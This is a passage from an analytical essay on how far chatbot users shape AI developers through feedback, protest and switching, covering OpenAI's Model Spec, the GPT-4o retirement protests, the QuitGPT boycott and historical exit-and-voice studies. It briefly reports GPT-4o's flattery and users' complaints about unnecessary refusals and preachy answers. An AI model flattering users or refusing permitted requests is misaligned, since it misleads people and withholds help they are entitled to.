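The reorganisation may have changed less than it seems. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so readers learn little from them about difficult cases. The 2025 participants spent their time on difficult cases, so another consultation might have supplied better examples.

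The public can still influence the Spec informally. In March 2026 OpenAI said that many changes since the first version had come from public feedback, and that it was investing in collective alignment. It has also released the Spec under an open licence that lets others reuse it. But *The Model Spec Feedback*, OpenAI's form for comments, is now closed.

Even after a developer changes the text, training may fail to change the model's behavior. OpenAI lists several ways this can happen: training may lag behind the text, accidentally teach the model something inconsistent with it, or produce a model that answers correctly in tests but not in unfamiliar situations. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI said its current models didn't yet fully reflect the newest version of the Spec and that it was exploring new training methods.

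The September 2025 wording doesn't establish that ChatGPT began writing political speeches it would previously have refused. The study came out before the change took effect, so it couldn't test this. OpenAI has since released tests that measure how well its models follow each section of the Spec. To trace the public's influence, someone would have to give the same political prompts to models from before and after the change, and ideally to a model trained without it. If that model isn't included, any difference might come from the many other changes between releases.

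### Who Anthropic consulted

When Anthropic announced its January 2026 constitution, it said it had sought feedback from outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier Claude models. The announcement doesn't describe a public survey or vote like the one in 2023.

At least one idea from the 2023 experiment reached a product. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, and credited its research on Collective Constitutional AI. Disability was also one of the areas where the publicly written constitution had produced the clearest improvements. The public had supplied a principle that Anthropic's own list lacked, and the company could adopt it without giving up anything it cared about.

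That is only one principle from the public's constitution. It is also hard to trace further. The earlier document was a list of separate principles, but the 2026 one mostly explains how Claude should think, so an idea can survive in it without having its own sentence.

Experts may well notice problems that a survey would miss. A theologian can explain why an answer about blood transfusions would offend a believer, and a lawyer can spot a rule that would be illegal in some countries. Their opinions are less useful as evidence of what users want, and Anthropic chose which experts to ask.

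In its constitution, Anthropic promises to explain its reasoning to Claude rather than simply dictate, to develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement, and to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it. These promises are not enforceable, and Anthropic keeps the final say. Anthropic makes no comparable promise to explain its decisions to users, such as someone who objects to how Claude talks about meat.

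### Advice, reasons and binding votes

Public input is advisory if the company can ignore it, and binding if the company has to act on it. A duty to give reasons falls between the two, because the company still decides but has to respond to the input. For example, US federal agencies making regulations generally have to invite comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down a regulation if they don't.

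OpenAI's study was advisory, and the company explained its refusals voluntarily. No major AI developer appears to have set up a process in 2026 that binds it to the public's decisions on its models' values or requires it to explain every refusal. The study's participants also had no leverage, unlike the paying customers whose protests helped bring back GPT-4o that same month.

A binding vote can also have almost no effect if the company sets the conditions. Facebook once let users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In a 2012 vote, about 670,000 people did, and 88% of them opposed the company's proposals, which included abolishing such votes. Facebook had around a billion users, so a binding result required some 300 million votes, and the company went ahead with its proposals.

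A company has good reason not to bind itself completely to public input. A thousand people ranking answers one at a time could approve a rule that is dangerous at scale, and the company would be responsible for the consequences. A duty to explain its decisions avoids this problem, and OpenAI has already done most of what such a duty would require. It has published the participants' responses, so outsiders can check whether its proposals reflect them fairly.

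Before its next consultation, OpenAI could promise to show participants the final wording, and to either adopt any proposal with broad enough support or publish a reply by a set date. This wouldn't have forced the company to allow tailored political messages, but it would have given the people who asked for erotica a date by which the company had to say whether the safeguards were ready.

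## Do developers change course when users leave or protest?

In August 2025, paying customers protested against OpenAI's removal of an older model, and some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI restored the model within days. In March 2026, it amended a contract with the Pentagon days after users began deleting ChatGPT in protest. So OpenAI does respond, at least to a large and sudden reaction, but both times it conceded less than many protesters wanted. Neither protest was about how the chatbot answers moral or political questions.

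### GPT-4o's removal and return

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, made it ChatGPT's default and removed GPT-4o for most users. It also replaced the menu of models with an "autoswitcher" that picked a version of GPT-5 for each question. Users had no warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. Some people had lost workflows that depended on an older model, while others felt they had lost a companion. One post that accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch got 10,000 upvotes.

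Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions about the launch on Reddit, several users there said they had cancelled their subscriptions. By Sunday 10 August Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. He also promised them higher limits on GPT-5, a label showing which model was answering, and a warmer tone. He wrote that suddenly removing models people relied on "was a mistake".

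OpenAI didn't publish the number of cancellations, so it's hard to tell how much they mattered. The concession was also fairly easy to make, since OpenAI already had the model, kept GPT-5 as the default, and didn't restore GPT-4o for people on the free plan. The autoswitcher had also broken down for part of the launch, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", in Altman's words. Some of the people complaining that weekend may have had no attachment to GPT-4o.

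Altman said that usage would guide how long the old model stayed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that in October he promised a version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users again petitioned against the decision, but this time the company went ahead.

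### Why the second protest failed

To justify the retirement, OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that people could now choose a "Friendly" style or adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That figure understates the share of people who still chose GPT-4o when they could, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, who first had to turn on a setting to see it. If 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. The 0.1% could also be a lot of people. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000, although fewer people use it on any one day.

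Still, 2% of paying customers is a small group, and by February many other customers had less reason to join a protest. In August, people who wanted a warm companion had complained alongside people whose work had been disrupted and people who had hit their usage limits. OpenAI fixed some of these problems over the next six months, which left those who wanted GPT-4o itself, and not something similar, protesting largely by themselves.

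OpenAI also gave 15 days' notice this time, which was better than none but well short of the several months Platformer had recommended. Notice seems to reduce the backlash. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it would retire three Claude 3 models and shut them off two months later. About 200 people held a mock funeral for Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse, but Anthropic faced nothing like the revolt against OpenAI that same week. ChatGPT's much larger audience probably explains part of the difference.

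OpenAI may have had reasons for retiring GPT-4o that no petition could have changed. Running old models costs money, and GPT-4o's warmth was hard to separate from the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to the model in April 2025.

The August protest therefore won users six more months with GPT-4o and some lasting changes to ChatGPT. Many of those changes were settings that gave individual users a better way to leave the default.

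### Protest by people who couldn't take the model with them

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the August protest by collecting the English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read all 1,482 posts, which came from 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. One user, who had a companion called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical purposes, and 6% expressed both attachment and dependence.

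Lai then used lists of phrases to find posts that mentioned losing a choice and posts that made claims about rights, such as a right to consent or to have a say in how OpenAI runs the service. Rights claims appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and in 14.9% of the others. Expressions of grief or betrayal were also more common in posts about lost choice (19.3% against 13.4%), but that gap could easily be due to chance. Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private grievances into a collective demand.

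This finding rests on few posts. Going by Lai's percentages, about 83 posts mentioned lost choice, and 23 of them claimed rights. Of the 83, 31 used strong words like "forced" or "imposed", and 16 of those 31 claimed rights. Only seven of the other 52 did, or about 13%, which is no higher than the rate among posts that never mentioned choice. So the whole difference comes from the 31 strongly worded posts. Lai treats the jump among these posts as suggestive, and describes the results as associations, not effects. A furious user may well write both "forced" and "my rights" without either idea leading to the other.

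A few people could also have produced much of the pattern. The ten most active accounts wrote 28.1% of the posts, and one account wrote 79.

Lai also asks why these users protested instead of moving to a rival. Many depended on ChatGPT for work or study. More unusually, they believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o. Earlier research by Jaime Banks found that when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services. People posting under #keep4o seldom talked about doing this. Lai argues that voice was their only option because they could not exit.

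This seems right about the model itself. OpenAI had not published GPT-4o's weights, so no other company could offer it and nobody could run it at home. But the posts are weak evidence about how many people moved to another chatbot, because someone who had happily switched to Claude had little reason to keep posting under a hashtag that asked OpenAI to bring a model back. Subscribers could also still cancel ChatGPT, and some did, which may have helped to get GPT-4o back.

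Lai's study also can't represent ChatGPT's users in general, because it covers nine days of English posts on one platform. Most users posted nothing, and the study can't show whether they were content, were indifferent or had already left.

Lai recommends that companies plan for the end of a model's life, with archives, optional access to old versions or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, it made no immediate change to the model in its API, the service through which developers build on its models, so people with some technical skill still had access to it.

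### The QuitGPT boycott

While GPT-4o's admirers were trying to keep using a model, another group was urging people to stop using ChatGPT altogether. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026) describes QuitGPT as a political and ethical campaign, unconnected with GPT-4o's retirement. It began with two main grievances:

- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. He gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a fund that opposes AI regulation, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026).
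- US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was screening résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model, as TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported.

The number of people who joined is uncertain. In February, TechRadar reported more than 17,000 signed pledges, by the organisers' count, while Futurism reported that the campaign claimed over 700,000 supporters. By June, the campaign's website claimed 4 million. These figures probably don't all count the same thing. The campaign invited people to quit ChatGPT, cancel a paid subscription or just spread the word, so a supporter might still have been using ChatGPT.

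The campaign gained a much bigger cause at the end of February. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI then agreed to supply its models for classified work. The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

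This time there are measurements that don't come from the organisers. Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart from 124th a month earlier.

These increases are large partly because few people uninstall an app on an ordinary day. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% that Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but that left them only about 2% below the previous week. Website visits fell further, by 17% from the week before. Worldwide, daily app users rose 3% on the Monday. These figures also don't measure how much revenue OpenAI lost, because deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription.

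If about 830,000 people had each cancelled a $20 monthly subscription for a year, OpenAI would have lost about $200 million, as much as it would receive from the Pentagon if paid in full. That is a large number of people, but not absurd for a campaign claiming millions of supporters. A boycott can also worry a company by damaging its reputation with people who never cancel.

### What OpenAI changed in the contract

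OpenAI's original contract with the Pentagon ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March, the company announced additional wording. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) reproduces the additions, which bar the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, even with personal data bought from commercial suppliers. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use the system.

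The surveillance wording answered the criticism that the first version of the contract didn't mention buying data, which can let a government learn where people go without asking a court. But the new text covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so it's less clear what happens when analysts looking for someone else come across information about Americans. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's muddled explanations that week only raised more questions. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the change, the two sides hadn't formally signed it.

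Axios linked the revision to the widespread backlash, and Altman admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". But OpenAI was losing customers at the same time as critics, not all of them users, were objecting to the contract's wording, so the timing can't show which had more effect. The combination may have mattered most, because the criticism identified which sentence to change and the uninstalls gave the company a reason to hurry.

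OpenAI presented the additions as clarifying its existing principles. The public's main success with the Model Spec had also been a clarification. People who wanted OpenAI to withdraw from military work got nothing, and the change didn't stop users from leaving. US uninstalls peaked at about three times their usual level in the week of 9 to 15 March, according to Huang (2026) in *State of AI 2026*. By then the new wording had been public for a week.

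The campaign's complaint about political donations was harder to settle with a change of wording. By September 2026 its organisers were putting pressure on politicians, who have power over AI companies, as well as appealing to customers. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* describes a coalition of more than 50 groups that asks politicians to pledge to refuse money from Leading the Future. A politician who takes the pledge makes the fund less useful, whatever OpenAI's president does.

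### Objecting to a company or to its model

The QuitGPT campaign protested whom OpenAI and its president gave money to and worked for, so someone could join it and still think ChatGPT's answers were fair. The new contract language limits what the Pentagon may do with a model, but it doesn't change how ChatGPT answers questions about abortion, immigration or eating meat.

The GPT-4o protest was closer to a dispute about a model's values, because users cared about how warmly it treated them. But many of the posts were about OpenAI's conduct, especially its failure to ask or warn anyone. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", a demand that doesn't specify how any model should behave.

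These episodes are therefore only indirect evidence about what would happen if users disliked a model's values. They show that OpenAI can act within days when enough people are angry about the same thing, but a complaint about values may not unite people. Nearly everyone who deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract wanted OpenAI to make roughly the same change, but if OpenAI made ChatGPT's answers about meat less balanced, it would please some users and annoy others.

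One complaint about the model's manner seems to have been common enough to get a response. In its January notice, OpenAI said users had told it that ChatGPT needed work on unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses", and it promised updates. This fits with a survey by Awan and colleagues, which found that false information and content filtering were the most common frustrations across all the chatbots it covered. Preachy answers annoy people with very different views on the issue, so a company can reduce the preaching without taking a side.

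Our user complains that ChatGPT is too reluctant to reach a moral conclusion, so an update like this might make things worse for her. If she had cancelled on 28 February because of that complaint, OpenAI would have had good reason to count her among the people who objected to the Pentagon contract.

### ChatGPT's falling market share

ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants had fallen to 46.4% by 31 May 2026, its lowest yet, as Pearl (2026) reported in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*. Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. ChatGPT's share could have fallen this far without anyone leaving, so the drop does not by itself show that users objected to OpenAI's behaviour or its model's values.

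The market was growing quickly. According to Sensor Tower (2026), the analytics firm that produced the figures, ChatGPT's app passed one billion monthly users in May, just as its share reached this low. If a market grows from 100 people to 200 while one product grows from 60 users to 93, the product's share falls from 60% to 46.5% even though it has gained 33 users and perhaps lost none.

People who use more than one assistant also make the figure harder to interpret. Sensor Tower measures unique users across apps and the web. If it counts a person once for each product, and four out of ten ChatGPT users start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share drops from 100% to 71% even though all ten still use it.

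Much of the decline also seems to have come before the boycott. Blacker (2026), in *Gen AI Chatbots*, used a different measure, limited to apps, and found that ChatGPT's share had already fallen from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026. Other measures give quite different pictures of its position:

| What the measure counts | Date | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot apps | January 2025 | 69.1% |
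| Chatbot apps | January 2026 | 45.3% |
| Unique users, apps and web | 31 May 2026 | 46.4% |
| Sessions on six chatbots | September 2026 | over 81% |

The last figure is an estimate by the firm Graphite, reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). It suggests that many people who try a rival still use ChatGPT for most of their questions, but the firms' methods differ too much to be sure.

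Users' reasons are even harder to determine. Huang attributes much of Gemini's growth to its place on Android phones, and people who start using the assistant that came with their phone may have had no complaint about ChatGPT. Pearl notes that ChatGPT also began showing advertisements in 2026 and that OpenAI was shifting its focus to business customers.

Claude's share in the United States rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May 2026, and Huang thinks many people who uninstalled ChatGPT in March moved to it. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT has led every day since, though by less than it did before. The boycott seems to have had a lasting effect, but Claude was also growing because professionals liked it.

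### Using several assistants

Most people don't seem to keep a second assistant ready. Blacker estimates that about 20% of people who use AI apps use at least two. Awan and colleagues found a figure of 82.4% among the enthusiasts they surveyed, but their survey also counted websites, and some respondents may have tried a second chatbot only once.

The share is growing, according to Blacker, and people who use several often divide their tasks among them. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026) reports that 60% of AI users use ChatGPT for shopping and 57% use Gemini. If both figures describe the same group, at least 17% of that group must use both for shopping.

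Someone with two assistants can leave one of them a little at a time. Our user could ask Claude about ethics and keep using ChatGPT for her spreadsheets. This takes her almost no effort, but it puts very little pressure on OpenAI, which keeps her subscription and may not notice that she has stopped asking one kind of question.

### What makes leaving costly

Moving to another assistant permanently is harder because users lose what the old one has saved about them. Companies trying to win customers have a reason to reduce this loss. Shortly before the Pentagon dispute broke out, Anthropic released a tool for importing memories into Claude, and Lee suggests that it may have helped new users commit to the switch.

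The law helps somewhat. People in the European Union have a right to receive the personal data they have given a company in a machine-readable format. Regulators' guidance generally doesn't extend this right to what the company has inferred from the data, and an inferred profile may be the hardest part of an assistant's memory to rebuild. The right also doesn't require a rival company to make good use of the data.

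Even a perfect transfer would have been little use to Rui's owner, because an import tool can transfer a user's preferences and past conversations but can't reproduce the way GPT-4o wrote. People in Lai's study had also spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and writing prompts that suited it, and much of that work was less useful with any other model, including OpenAI's own replacement. These users stood to lose about as much by staying with OpenAI as by leaving.

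Habit may also keep people from leaving. In Awan and colleagues' survey, people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. The first group may have grown used to it, or people who switch between products may be harder to please.

Employees often can't choose which model they use. If a firm has bought one assistant and forbids putting its documents into any other, a worker who dislikes the model's answers can avoid it only by working without an assistant. Her employer may be able to switch more easily. Awan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, in which most organisations were already using several models at once. Such a firm can shift work between suppliers without retraining everybody, and its account is worth far more than one subscription.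 The worker's best chance of changing the model she uses is therefore to complain to her employer, who can threaten to move the whole staff to another supplier.

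## Does an easy exit weaken voice?

An employer that can move its whole staff to another supplier has a stronger voice because it could leave. Hirschman was more worried about the opposite case, in which the people with the best complaints leave and the organisation doesn't improve. Research on emigrants, airline passengers, parents and Reddit users suggests that both happen. The outcome seems to depend largely on whether the organisation loses anything it needs when people leave. If a user fixes a chatbot's answers in the settings and keeps paying, the company loses nothing, so personalisation is probably a case where exit weakens voice.

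### The railway and the school

Hirschman got the idea from the Nigerian railway of the 1960s. It was losing freight to lorries, even on long hauls of peanuts from the north of the country, where a railway should have had the advantage. Hirschman thought the competition had helped to keep the railway bad, though most economists would have expected it to force the railway to improve. The shippers who suffered most from delays, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries. The state covered the railway's losses, so its managers had little reason to worry about the lost revenue, and the remaining customers put up with the service.

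His other example was a state school in decline. The parents who care most about education, and can afford it, move their children to private schools. They are also the parents who would have noticed what was going wrong and pestered the head teacher about it. Schoppa adds in *Taking Voice Seriously* that officials may even welcome a quieter life once the complainers have gone.

Easy exit can weaken voice partly because the customers who value quality most may be the first to leave when it falls, if a better but more expensive alternative exists. A price increase, by contrast, first drives away those who value the product least. A firm whose quality falls can therefore lose a large share of its useful critics even if few customers leave.

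Hirschman also thought that complaints carry more weight when the people making them might leave, because managers can safely ignore a critic who has nowhere to go. So he didn't conclude that organisations should lock people in. He cared about loyalty because the most useful critic is someone who could leave but hasn't yet.

### Ten complaints in a hundred

Suppose a chatbot has 100 subscribers who all pay the same. Ten of them dislike a default enough to complain, and the company will change it if it gets eight complaints. If all ten stay, the company changes the default. If five leave first, the company gets only five complaints, keeps the default and loses 5% of its revenue. The five who left may be happy with their new chatbot, but the others still have a default that the company would have changed if all ten had stayed.

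Now let the company take a complaint more seriously when the person might leave. If *L* of the ten have already left, and each remaining complaint counts *w* times as much as one from a captive customer, the company changes the default when

(10 − *L*) × *w* ≥ 8

| Critics who leave | Complaints left | Revenue lost | Weight each complaint needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 2% | 1.0 |
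| 5 | 5 | 5% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 8% | 4.0 |

An easy exit helps the critics if it adds weight to complaints faster than it removes the people who make them. If five critics leave and the company then counts each remaining complaint double, the five who stay count as ten and win.

The extra weight could come from money. Suppose the change would cost the company 7% of its revenue. If five critics have already left for good, making the change would protect at most the 5% that the other five pay, so the company refuses. If all ten stay and threaten to leave together, 10% is at stake and the company gives in. The threat works better than the departures because the company can still keep all the money by making the change.

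Departures can also make other users aware of a problem. If the five leave publicly, and three of the 90 quiet users realise they dislike the default too, the company gets its eight complaints after all.

### Complaining with no way out

Some political scientists think complaints have force only if they are backed by a threat to leave. Schoppa describes a formal model by William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder in which a government takes something from its citizens, who can leave, protest or put up with it. The government gives way only if it needs a citizen to stay and that citizen has a realistic option to leave. Their example is the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. The Wallenbergs didn't have to campaign for low taxes on capital, because even Social Democratic governments knew the family could move its capital abroad.

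Schoppa objects to the model's assumptions that people have already organised and that the government already knows how its policies affect them. He borrows an example about a dictator who is considering raising the price of water fivefold. Nobody can do without water or find it cheaper elsewhere, so people who would normally stay quiet see that everyone around them is in the same position, and they join the protests. The dictator also learns from the first small protests how the policy affects people, and he can back down long before the crowd is big enough to overthrow him.

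Putting the two arguments together, Schoppa expects organisations to respond best when leaving is very easy or almost impossible, and worst in between. In the middle, leaving is too hard for most people, but the possibility of leaving still discourages them from organising. He uses this to argue against school vouchers, which he thinks would often give parents a choice between only a few nearby schools.

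Chatbot users may be in this middle zone, since they can easily try a rival but lose their saved history if they move for good. But Schoppa's curve is a theoretical sketch and isn't based on data. It also assumes that complaining always takes the same effort, whereas a chatbot user can press thumbs-down with almost no effort but might have to spend weeks organising a campaign. He ends by asking for studies that cover the full range of how hard it is to leave. Existing studies each cover a small part of that range.

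### Swedish emigrants and the unions

About 1.3 million Swedes, a quarter of the population, emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States. In *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2018) found that the towns that lost more people ended up with stronger unions, the opposite of what we would expect if emigration drained a place of its critics.

A brutal local employer might both drive people out and crush the union, so Karadja and Prawitz couldn't simply compare places with more and less emigration. They needed something that caused emigration without otherwise affecting politics. Severe frosts between 1864 and 1867 ruined harvests and set off the first wave of departures. The frosts drove out more people where the journey to Gothenburg or Malmö was short, and over 95% of emigrants sailed from those two ports. Frost and living near a port may each affect local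 politics in other ways, so Karadja and Prawitz controlled for both and relied only on the combination of the two. The first emigrants then sent home letters and prepaid tickets, which kept emigration high in the same places for decades.

By their estimates, doubling a municipality's emigration raised membership of the unions and the Social Democratic Party by 2.3 percentage points, enough to lift an average municipality to the 90th percentile. Ten per cent more emigration added 1.2 points to the left's share of the vote between 1911 and 1921, and 0.3 points to participation in the general strike of 1909. Places with more emigration also spent more on welfare, already in 1918, when the richest residents could have up to 40 votes each in local elections. This suggests that local elites were making concessions.

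Karadja and Prawitz think the best explanation is bargaining power. Employers could sack, evict and blacklist workers who joined a union. A worker with a brother in America risked less by joining, because he had somewhere to go. Unions in Stockholm ran English classes and helped members emigrate.

The town of Ljusne shows how this could work. One employer owned every building there and banned union organising. In 1906, after the local Social Democratic club sent the king an inflammatory telegram, the company fired the club's leaders and had the police threaten others with eviction. More than a hundred workers left for America instead of giving in. National newspapers covered the story, and the owner's reputation suffered. When the plant closed the following year, the company announced pensions for its older workers. Leaving had drawn national attention to the workers' protest, but Ljusne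 had also lost a hundred people willing to stand up to their employer.

Other explanations are possible. Emigration also seems to have raised wages and sped up industrial growth, which would have given unions more workers to recruit. Karadja and Prawitz found less evidence that emigrants were sending American ideas home. Free churches and temperance lodges, which had strong American influences, didn't grow faster where emigration was higher.

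The result is disputed. Pettersson-Lidbom (2022), in a comment also called *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, argued that it doesn't hold with better control variables, a better measure of emigration, or statistical tests that properly allow for similarities between neighbouring places. The choice of test matters because the study covered about 2,400 municipalities but used only 32 weather stations. Many municipalities therefore shared a frost record, so the study contains far less independent information than the number of municipalities suggests.

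Karadja and Prawitz (2020) had already answered an earlier version of the criticism in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's “Exit, Voice and Political Change”*. They said that Pettersson-Lidbom's method of comparing places removed most of the variation they needed, and that their results held when they compared groups of municipalities with similar frosts. The criticism appeared in a journal after that reply, so the argument isn't settled. If Sweden resembled the Nigerian railway, emigration should have weakened the unions, but neither side found that it did.

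### Mexican villages after the crash

Mexico looks much more like the railway. After the revolution, villagers could petition for land from the large estates. Petitioning was dangerous because landowners attacked petitioners and officials could punish them while they waited for an answer. Many people went to work in the United States instead. Then the stock market crash of 1929 cut off emigration for reasons unrelated to village politics.

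Sellars (2016) used the crash to compare areas of high and low emigration before and after the exit closed. Before 1929, land reform lagged in high-emigration areas. After 1930, the pattern reversed. Sellars also found signs of emigration working as an "exit valve" in El Salvador, before and after the 1969 war with Honduras.

The University of Oxford's summary of Sellars's book gives two reasons why an open exit might have this effect. People who can leave put less into a risky campaign at home. People who can't leave also hold back, because they expect the campaign to fail without the others. The second reason makes the damage worse than the chatbot example implied. If five critics know that the company needs eight complaints, they may not complain either, and the company gets no complaints at all.

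In *Seminar Summary*, Frim-Abrams reports Sellars's argument that departures can weaken campaigns and let the authorities avoid reform, which persuades still more people to leave. Landowners understood that they could keep their estates by encouraging the peasants who were organising to emigrate, instead of repressing them.

The crash closed the exit, but it also sent many emigrants home, and Sellars thinks they were important to the land movement after 1930. Families who had lived on wages from the United States may also have wanted land more urgently once the wages stopped. The reversal is good evidence that emigration had been holding reform back, but we can't use it to separate the effect of people being unable to leave from the effect of people coming back.

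*Emigration and Political Contestation* similarly finds, across many countries, that more emigration reduces political violence. People can stop fighting and still complain, though, so this isn't quite the same as reducing voice.

The difference between Sweden and Mexico makes sense given who wanted the emigrants to stay. Swedish landowners worried about running short of labour, and others worried about losing conscripts. A public commission spent years looking for ways to stop emigration and in 1913 recommended improving conditions for ordinary people. Mexican landowners, by contrast, were glad when people who might claim part of their estates left.

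### East Germany in 1989

East Germany's rulers also let critics leave. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* draws on more than 20,000 pages of declassified applications to leave the country. Active opponents were more likely than others to get permission, though the state was also more likely to punish them for applying. Leaving was easier for pensioners and harder for professionals. The government was keeping people whose work it needed and getting rid of opponents and pensioners.

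In 1989 East Germany lost control of who left. Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans went west within weeks. Some demonstrators in Leipzig had been shouting that they wanted to get out, but others began to chant "We're staying here". Hirschman returned to the subject in 1993, in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*. He accepted that emigration and protest had together brought down the regime, although they had been alternatives for most of the country's history.

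Pfaff, in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the mass departures gave protesters a focal point. Under a dictatorship, unhappy people can't easily tell how many others feel the same, but East Germans could see thousands of people abandoning their homes. In an earlier study with Hyojoung Kim that compared East German counties, however, Pfaff found that protest rose with emigration only up to a point and fell where emigration was heaviest, presumably because too many of the people who might have organised a march had gone.

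It mattered a great deal that the East Germans' departures were public. A person cancels a chatbot subscription alone, and other users find out only if she tells them or if so many people cancel at once that journalists notice. East Germans also risked prison by protesting, so they needed reassurance more than someone deciding whether to post a complaint about a chatbot does.

### Airlines, schools and Reddit

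Commercial evidence is closer to the case of chatbots. In *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (2021), Joshua Gans, Avi Goldfarb and Mara Lederman studied tweets sent to major American airlines. Complaints rose when flights ran late, and they rose more where the airline dominated the airport. Hirschman would have predicted this, since passengers with few alternatives have to complain rather than switch.

Gans and colleagues give a different reason for the complaints. An airline with little competition earns more from each customer, so it loses more when one leaves, and passengers may complain because they expect a response. On this account, passengers can still leave, with some inconvenience, and the airline listens because their business is valuable. Either way, we can't tell from the number of complaints whether the airline's flights became more punctual.

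The evidence on schools is weaker. Mark Schneider, Paul Teske and colleagues (1997) compared parents in two pairs of similar American school districts, where one district in each pair gave parents more choice among its public schools. Parents who had chosen a school were more likely to volunteer there and join the parents' association. This may be because choice encourages voice, or because parents who take the trouble to choose a school are the sort who volunteer anyway. The study also measured what parents did at the school they joined, while Hirschman was worried about the school they left. A better test would use schools that allocate places by lottery, and track parents' complaints at the schools the winners leave.

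Smith and Hill (2026), in *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, compared exit and voice directly. Volunteer moderators run each of Reddit's communities, and members can leave whenever they like. Smith and Hill took 316 communities that had been through a public row involving moderators, and divided the period from September 2020 to May 2022 into stretches of about five weeks. For each stretch they measured three things:

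- voice, as the number of negative comments about moderators per day
- exit, as the share of regular posters who stopped posting for at least three weeks
- change, meaning that the community added, removed or retitled a rule, or that a moderator joined or left

Change was more likely when members complained more. In an otherwise typical community, the chance of a change was 22% when members made 0.1 negative comments a day and 38% when they made 1.23. Departures made almost no difference. The chance was 32% when no regulars left and 33% when 2.2% of them did. Smith and Hill suggest that moderators can learn from complaints what to fix, while people stop posting for many reasons, such as the end of the football season.

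They also expected complaints to have more effect when more people were leaving, but found no sign of it. That finding is fairly firm within the usual range of departures. By their margins of error, the link between complaints and change could be anywhere from about 15% weaker to about 15% stronger in a community losing 2.2% of its regulars than in one losing none. We can't learn much from their data about a mass departure. If the same margins are extended to a community losing 20% of its regulars, the link could disappear or more than double.

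The changes may have caused some of the complaints, because an unpopular new rule produces angry comments in the same five-week period, though complaints also predicted changes in the next one. A new rule could equally be a crackdown on the people complaining. Moderators are also unpaid and lose no income when a member leaves, so a company that sells subscriptions has more reason to care about people leaving.

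Smith and Hill didn't test Hirschman's main claim, that an easy exit reduces the number of complaints. But leaving a Reddit community takes almost no effort, and in most of the periods they studied, some members still complained about the moderators.

### What the findings turn on

Whether an easy exit weakens voice depends partly on who leaves. An organisation loses little voice if the people who go would have kept quiet anyway, but a great deal if they were the ones who understood the problem. Their departure can also change what the remaining group wants. Auer and Schaub (2024), in *Replication data for: Mass emigration and the erosion of liberal democracy*, link the retreat of liberal politics in some places to the kind of people who emigrate.

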